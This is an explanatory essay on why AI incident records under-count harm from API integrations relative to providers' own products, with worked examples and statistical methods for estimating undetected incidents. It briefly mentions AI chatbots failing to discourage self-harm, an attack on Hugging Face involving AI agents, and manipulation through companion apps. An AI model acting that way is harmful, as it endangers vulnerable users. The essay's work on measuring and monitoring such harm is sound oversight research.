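The numbers in this example are invented. A provider's model handles a billion sessions in a year, and the true rate of harm is the same in the provider's own products as in products built on its API.

| | First-party products | Integrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions (E) | 600 million | 400 million | 1,000 million |
| True incidents per million sessions (λ) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
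| Detection probability (d) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| True incidents | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Recorded incidents (R) | 600 | 40 | 640 |
| Share of true incidents | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Share of recorded incidents | 94% | 6% | 100% |

First-party products account for 60% of harmful incidents but 94% of recorded ones. For each incident in an integration, 1.5 occur in first-party products, but the record contains 15 because detection is ten times as likely there. If the provider doubled its detection rate on both routes, it would know about twice as many incidents, but 94% of them would still be first-party, because only the ratio between the two detection rates affects the shares.

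Nobody has measured d for AI products, so 0.5 and 0.05 are guesses, but gaps of this size do occur in police records of road injuries. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites a French study in which the police knew of 37.7% of casualties and a Hyderabad study in which they knew of 2.3% of non-fatal injuries treated in outpatient clinics. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different kinds of injury. The paper also distinguishes injured people who never seek care from those a clinic treats without notifying anyone. Providers can miss incidents in integrations in both ways. A user may never connect an illness with the app's advice, and a pharmacy that hears of the illness may not tell the provider.

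An analyst who has only the sessions and the recorded incidents would calculate one incident per million first-party sessions and 0.1 per million in integrations. Integrations would look ten times as safe. That could even be true, since very different true rates would leave the same 40 incidents in the record:

| True incidents per million integration sessions (λ) | Detection probability (d) | True incidents | Recorded incidents |
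|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 200 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 800 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.017 | 2,400 | 40 |

In the first row, integrations are ten times as safe as first-party products and just as visible, while in the last they are three times as dangerous and almost invisible. An analyst can't tell from the record alone which row is right. Waiting for more data won't help, because ten times as many sessions would produce about 400 recorded incidents in every row. As Brennan and colleagues put it, the same counts can come from many events that people rarely report or from few events that they often report.

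A common way around this is to look for factors that influence only reporting or only harm. For instance, if some integrators had a report button for reasons unrelated to how dangerous their products were, comparing their counts with those of other integrators would give some information about d. The route itself can't be used this way, because it probably influences both. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) shows that fitting its model can't establish whether a given factor affects reporting or harm, so the analyst has to decide that beforehand.

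Some standard checks can also give false comfort. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), which discusses bias in AI incident databases, suggests the E-value, a measure of how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a difference between two groups. For a risk ratio RR, it is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). The E-value deals with hidden causes of harm, so the recorded tenfold difference in the example looks very robust, with an E-value of about 19.5, even though a tenfold difference in detection explains all of it. The paper's other suggestion, to calculate the range of true rates that the unreported incidents allow, is more useful. If the analyst knows only that d in integrations is between 0.01 and 1, the true rate is between 0.1 and 10 per million.

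### Borrowing the first-party rate

Because that range is so wide, an analyst may prefer to use the rate from the provider's own products, where detection is better. Suppose the provider has established that d is 0.5 there. The first-party rate is then 2 per million, and applying it to all one billion sessions gives 2,000 incidents.

This estimate is exactly right if integrations have the same rate. If their true rate is 6 per million, because many are companion apps, there are really 3,600 incidents and the estimate is 44% too low. If it is 0.5 per million, because most are tools for tasks like invoicing, there are 1,400 and the estimate is 43% too high. Using the first-party rate for integrations can therefore make the estimate too high or too low. Applying the first-party detection probability to all recorded incidents, however, understates the number of incidents whenever detection is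 worse in integrations. Dividing all 640 recorded incidents by 0.5 gives 1,280, which is 36% too low even when the two true rates are equal.

Mengesha and colleagues had to borrow in this way to estimate in how many conversations a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when an American sought support. No source covered all chatbots, so they started from OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users and its reports on how often its models responded badly. They assumed that both applied to the other large platforms and scaled up by the platforms' traffic.

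They estimated about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which people sought this kind of support tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third even though the number that went badly grew. In the AI Incident Database, they found six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts for 2025 that fit their question. Comparing those six cases with the 4 million conversations gives an idea of how little of this problem reaches the press, though the ratio isn't a detection probability, because a bad reply doesn't always hurt anyone.

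Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is weakest where it applies figures from one company's product to users of another's. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so a growing share of the total rested on these borrowed figures. They suggest a separate analysis for character apps, which are popular with teenagers and designed to be agreeable.

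### When use moves from one route to another

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are safer to rely on than absolute numbers, because a bias that stays the same in both years cancels out. That works if the mix of routes also stays the same. Suppose that in the second year of the invented example, 200 million sessions move from the provider's own products to integrations and nothing else changes. There are still 2,000 true incidents, but the record now contains 460 (400 from first-party products and 60 from integrations), 28% fewer than the year before. Anyone reading only the total would think the model had become safer, although both true rates and both detection probabilities were constant. Such a shift is plausible, given how quickly Anthropic's sales have moved toward the big cloud companies, where it can often see less.

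Detection also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, says that the incident figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish partly reflect how much each company invests in detection. A provider that buys better detectors will look more dangerous for a while. In the AI Incident Database, according to the same paper, public excitement about AI brings in more reports, but familiar kinds of failure get less coverage. The paper says under-reporting is probably by far the larger problem.

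Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a press-based record against a better one. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 reports. The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting didn't raise the correlation much. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although the state received at least one report every month.

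The comparison is slightly unfair because the database's editors don't try to collect every minor crash. But self-driving cars should also be an easy case, because crashes happen in public and the car's operator is usually obvious, whereas an integration may not name its model anywhere.

### When the record contains no incidents

For many integrations the number of known incidents is zero, and it is tempting to treat this as good news. How good depends on E and d. If the expected number of recorded incidents were 3, the chance of seeing none would be about 5% (e⁻³). So an analyst who sees none can say with roughly 95% confidence that E × λ × d is below 3, which gives an upper bound for the true rate:

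λ < 3 / (E × d)

With 400 million integration sessions and perfect detection (d = 1), the upper bound is 0.0075 incidents per million sessions, or at most three incidents in total. With d = 0.05, it is 0.15 per million, or up to 60 incidents, none of them detected. If d could be as low as 0.01, the bound rises to 0.75 per million. If nobody could trace an integration incident to the model, d is zero and there is no bound.

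Medical researchers call the version without d the rule of three. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of n patients in a trial had a particular side effect, the upper limit for its probability is 3/n. The paper tells reviewers to first ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects, which is a question about d. *Missing data as data* illustrates the same point with a survey in which no one reports a burglary. If 99% of a city's residents answered, burglary must be at least rare there, but it may not be if only 10% did.

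Drug safety also has a rule that AI companies might consider adopting. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance advises drug companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in. For a side effect found only after the trials, the preferred method is to apply the rule of three to the patients in the trials. This can make some side effects look more common than they are. The same caution applies to the 0.15 per million above, which is the highest rate consistent with the evidence, not an estimate of the likely rate.

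The bound also assumes that incidents happen independently. If one bad update caused 50 incidents in a single afternoon, they would behave more like one event, and the formula would bound the number of bad afternoons instead of the number of people harmed. Abraham and colleagues avoid some of these mistakes by calling the first phase of their scheme "No Evidenced Occurrence", which they define as an absence of evidence, not evidence of absence.

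### Separate estimates for each route

The easiest correction is for a provider to publish session counts, known incidents and its best guess at d separately for its own products, its direct API and each cloud reseller, instead of adding them together. Readers would at least see that 40 incidents from integrations and 600 from first-party products had very different chances of being noticed. Where nobody can make a reasonable guess, the table should leave that entry blank. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and treat that as a finding.

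Outsiders usually can't do this themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, didn't code the provider, the deployer or the channel each report came through. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that listed companies disclose to investors, and its main analysis links each incident to the company behind the AI system but not to the maker of the underlying model. Including such component makers didn't change the results. This is only mildly reassuring, because a researcher can include a model's maker only if somebody has identified the model.

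A route can also be too broad a category. The 800 true incidents in integrations could consist of 175 in business tools and 625 in companion apps:

| | Business tools | Companion apps |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 350 million | 50 million |
| True incidents per million sessions | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Detection probability | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| True incidents | 175 | 625 |
| Recorded incidents | 35 | 5 |

An analyst who measured detection among the business tools, where companies are more likely to cooperate, would find d = 0.2. Applying that value to all 40 recorded incidents would give an estimate of 200 true incidents instead of 800. Splitting the data further would fix this, but with five recorded incidents in one group, chance would strongly affect the estimate.

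### Planted cases, panels and donated logs

Planting cases whose answer is known measures d more directly. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) does this with police records. It takes confirmed collisions with animals, relabels a quarter, half or three-quarters of them as ordinary crashes, and checks whether its method for estimating under-reporting gets the gap right. A second test measures how many of the hidden collisions the model can still identify individually.

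A provider could do something similar, with an integrator's consent, by mixing artificial conversations with obviously harmful replies into the app's traffic and counting how many the detectors flag. If the detectors caught 20 out of 400, d would be about 5%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 8%. Based on the 40 recorded incidents, the estimate of the true number would then be about 500 to 1,300.

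But this tests the detectors, and in integrations much of the record has to come from people. In the invented example, the 0.05 could come from multiplying the probabilities of four steps: the victim or a relative blames the app (50%), they complain to the integrator or a journalist (50%), that person passes the complaint on (40%), and somebody identifies the model (50%). An artificial conversation tests none of these steps. Fake complaints to support desks could test the third, if the integrator agreed and its staff didn't know, but testers can't fake a death to see whether a relative would blame the app. Planted cases may also be easier to spot than real ones, because whoever writes them already knows what the harm is.

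Another option is a panel of integrators who agree to look actively for harm for a year and report all of it, so that d is close to 1 for their products. A group of fully reported cases lets the analyst separate the true rate from the reporting rate, which is the problem Stoner and colleagues faced. They had no such group for tuberculosis in Brazil at the local level, so they used outside estimates, which put the national detection rate at 84% to 91%. No comparable outside estimate exists for AI integrations.

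Suppose a panel covers 20 million sessions and finds 40 incidents. The rate is then 2 per million, with a 95% range of about 1.4 to 2.7, or 570 to 1,090 incidents across all 400 million integration sessions. That would be much narrower than a range of 0.1 to 10. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* describes audit data from the organisations that run the systems as the most direct source for this kind of figure.

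Careful integrators are probably more likely to join a panel. A bank with a compliance department might volunteer, while the maker of a careless companion app probably wouldn't, so the panel would underestimate the rate of harm among the others. Paying integrators, or making participation a condition of a discount, would help somewhat. A panel is also too small to measure the rarest harms. If an integration causes one death per 100 million sessions, a panel of 20 million sessions will most likely contain none.

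Users can bypass the integrator by donating their conversations to independent researchers, who read them and ask the users what happened next. This could reveal outcomes that no provider can see. But at 2 incidents per million sessions, a million donated sessions would contain only two incidents on average, with about a one in seven chance of containing none. Donation would work better for frequent warning signs, such as an app that gives wrong doses in one conversation out of 500. It also misses people who are ashamed of their conversations and people who have died, unless their families share the logs, as Adam Raine's parents did.

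Researchers could also sample conversations that no detector had flagged, donated by users or an integrator. *Counting the Uncounted* takes this approach to police crash reports. Because it has only one source of cases, it checks the unflagged reports directly and compares the total with the number expected from outside figures. This is the best check available for a common problem, but a rare one would require an enormous sample. If researchers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and found no harm, the rule of three would still allow up to 300 incidents per million, 150 times the rate in the example.

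One application to AI, the *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), tests a ranking of security risks against a large set of incidents that a classifier had sorted into categories. It rightly corrects the counts for false alarms and missed cases. But for 16 of the 20 categories, nobody had measured how many harm incidents the classifier missed, so the analysis assumed that the classifier found about 1% of them, with a wide margin. If an analyst assumed the same about d in the invented example, the 40 recorded incidents could stand for anything from about 1,100 to 160,000, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumption. In one category, only 13% of the classifier's labels were correct, and at that rate only about five of the 40 recorded incidents would be genuine.

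### Estimates from overlapping lists

The overlap between two incomplete lists of incidents can be used to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose a provider knows of 60 incidents, a consumer group knows of 40, and 12 are on both lists. The provider has found 12 of the consumer group's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all incidents, the total would be 200. The two lists contain 88 different incidents, so 112 would be on neither. The general formula for the total is n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents on both.

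Biologists first used the formula to count fish, and governments now use related methods to count people who are hard to find. The British Home Office used one to estimate that there were 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013, when 2,744 cases were known, according to Binette and Steorts (2021) in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* concluded that routine telephone surveillance in the Italian region of Marche had found only about 14% of cases of one type of sudden paralysis in children.

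*Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) explains that capture-recapture normally assumes that the lists are independent, that the population doesn't change in the meantime, and that every case has the same chance of getting onto a given list. The paper offers a way to calculate confidence intervals that hold up better when the lists aren't independent. AI incidents would probably badly violate the assumptions of independence and equal chance.

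The two lists are not independent if incidents from one are added to the other. If six of the 12 shared incidents are on the consumer group's list only because the provider told the group about them, they are not evidence of how much the group finds by itself. Without them, the group has 34 incidents, of which six are shared, and the estimate becomes 60 × 34 / 6 = 340, so the original figure of 200 was much too low.

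*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) tested this with three simulated lists and a true population of 200,000. Some cases on the first two lists were referred to the third. A model that assumed independence estimated 154,400 people, and its narrow 95% range of 153,700 to 155,100 gave no sign of the error. The problem was worse with real data on drug users in England, where four models each fit the data perfectly but gave estimates from 288,000 to 927,000. Binette and Steorts explain that more careful statistics can't settle such cases because the estimates depend on an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones, which can't be tested with the data.

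Lists of AI incidents draw on each other by design, since signatories of the Code search the incident databases and the databases' editors read the providers' reports. An article in a major newspaper is also likely to get an incident into both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Mengesha and colleagues sensibly use the two databases only to set a minimum number of incidents.

The difference in detection rates between routes causes a separate error, even when the lists are independent. In the example with 1,200 first-party and 800 integration incidents, suppose one list contains 40% of the first-party incidents and 4% of the integration incidents, and another contains 30% and 3%. The lists then contain 512 and 384 incidents, and on average they share 145. The formula gives about 1,360 incidents, although the true total is 2,000, because both lists consist mostly of first-party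 incidents, which are easier to detect. Calculating each route separately removes this error on average, but the lists would share only about one integration incident. If they shared two, the estimate for integrations would be 384 instead of 800, and if they shared none, there would be no estimate.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) develops a more elaborate version, which estimates unseen incidents separately for each region or period and accounts for the number of deaths in each incident. A similar method would suit AI, where one incident may involve a single customer and another a network of dating apps with 25,000 users. But the paper treats the reporting systems as the same everywhere, while some routes to AI models lack the provider's own detectors.

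The estimate can also be too high. If one list records that FoloToy's bear gave a child bad advice and another records that GPT-4o did, an editor may not notice that both entries describe the same incident. Missing four of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 300.

None of these methods is good enough alone. I expect the most from a panel that includes some small companion apps, checked against planted cases where the provider can see the text. An estimate from overlapping lists may be worth calculating as a rough minimum, if someone first removes the cases that one list got from the other.

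### Whether the skew matters for systemic risk

Under Measure 3.4 of the Code, signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, taking into account what they know about serious incidents. If that knowledge comes mostly from their own products, the estimates could have the same skew.

There is a good argument that uneven detection mostly doesn't affect providers' risk estimates. The whole world would notice an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack that shut down a power grid, whether the attacker had used ChatGPT or an obscure app on Amazon Bedrock. Nothing on that scale has happened, so providers can't base their estimates on counts of past disasters and rely mainly on tests of what a model can do. Measure 4.1 of the Code, in Zacherl's copy, likewise has signatories define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities, with risk estimates as an optional addition.

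The arithmetic supports this argument. If a type of disaster hasn't occurred in three years, and everybody would have noticed it, the rule of three still puts the upper limit on its rate at one a year. No government would accept a risk that high, so even a perfect record is far too short to prove that a model is safe. Raising d in integrations from 0.05 to 1 would barely change the direct estimate for such a disaster.

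But people can notice a disaster without being able to trace it to a model. OpenAI could link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents because it ran them and had their logs. If a customer with zero data retention had run the same agents through a cloud reseller, the attack would have been just as visible, but OpenAI might never have been able to confirm that its model was involved. After a true catastrophe, investigators would search much harder, with court orders for every company in the chain, but they still couldn't recover text that no company had kept.

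How much this matters depends on what the provider needs to know. Under the Code, serious incidents and near misses involving similar models can also be a reason to reassess a safety framework, so a provider doesn't always need proof that its own model was responsible. But someone has to know that an AI model was involved, and that may not be obvious when, for example, a power grid shuts down.

Near misses are the stronger reason to worry about the skew. Someone who tries to design a pathogen and fails leaves no victims, so the only evidence may be the conversation, and who can read it depends on whether it took place in a first-party product or an integration. In another invented example, there are 100 serious attempts each year in first-party products and 100 in integrations, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, which means one catastrophe every five years on average. If the provider detects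 half of the first-party attempts and 5% of those in integrations, it knows of 55 attempts a year and, counting only those, would expect one catastrophe about every 18 years.

Nobody knows whether one attempt in 1,000 succeeds or one in a million. This uncertainty is far larger than the error from the skew, so capability tests deserve most of the attention. But a laboratory test can't measure how many people are trying, or how often the safeguards on a particular route stop them, and a provider needs both to estimate a probability. Learning of the gap in the safeguards on Anthropic's feedback platforms was enough by itself to change a risk rating. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* notes that aviation has a mature system for confidential reports of near misses, while fields such as healthcare AI have less standardised ones.

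The argument that everybody would notice also fits some systemic risks much better than others. The Code's list includes harmful manipulation, which could spread through thousands of small companion apps without any one event that a newspaper would report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* suggests that incident records may undercount such slow harms, including emotional dependency and subtle persuasion. For these harms, d may be close to zero in integrations. A capability test can show that a model is persuasive, but not what an integrator tells it to persuade people of.

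So a signatory can largely ignore the skew when it bases an estimate on a capability test. When it uses the number of known attempts, or the absence of any, it should state which routes that evidence came from and how the result would change if d were, say, 0.01 on the other routes. The Code already includes a request for a safety margin that allows for the limits of an assessment. Cloud resellers could make a smaller margin reasonable, with little loss of privacy, by giving providers monthly counts of the requests the classifiers blocked, broken down by type of danger and without the text of the requests.
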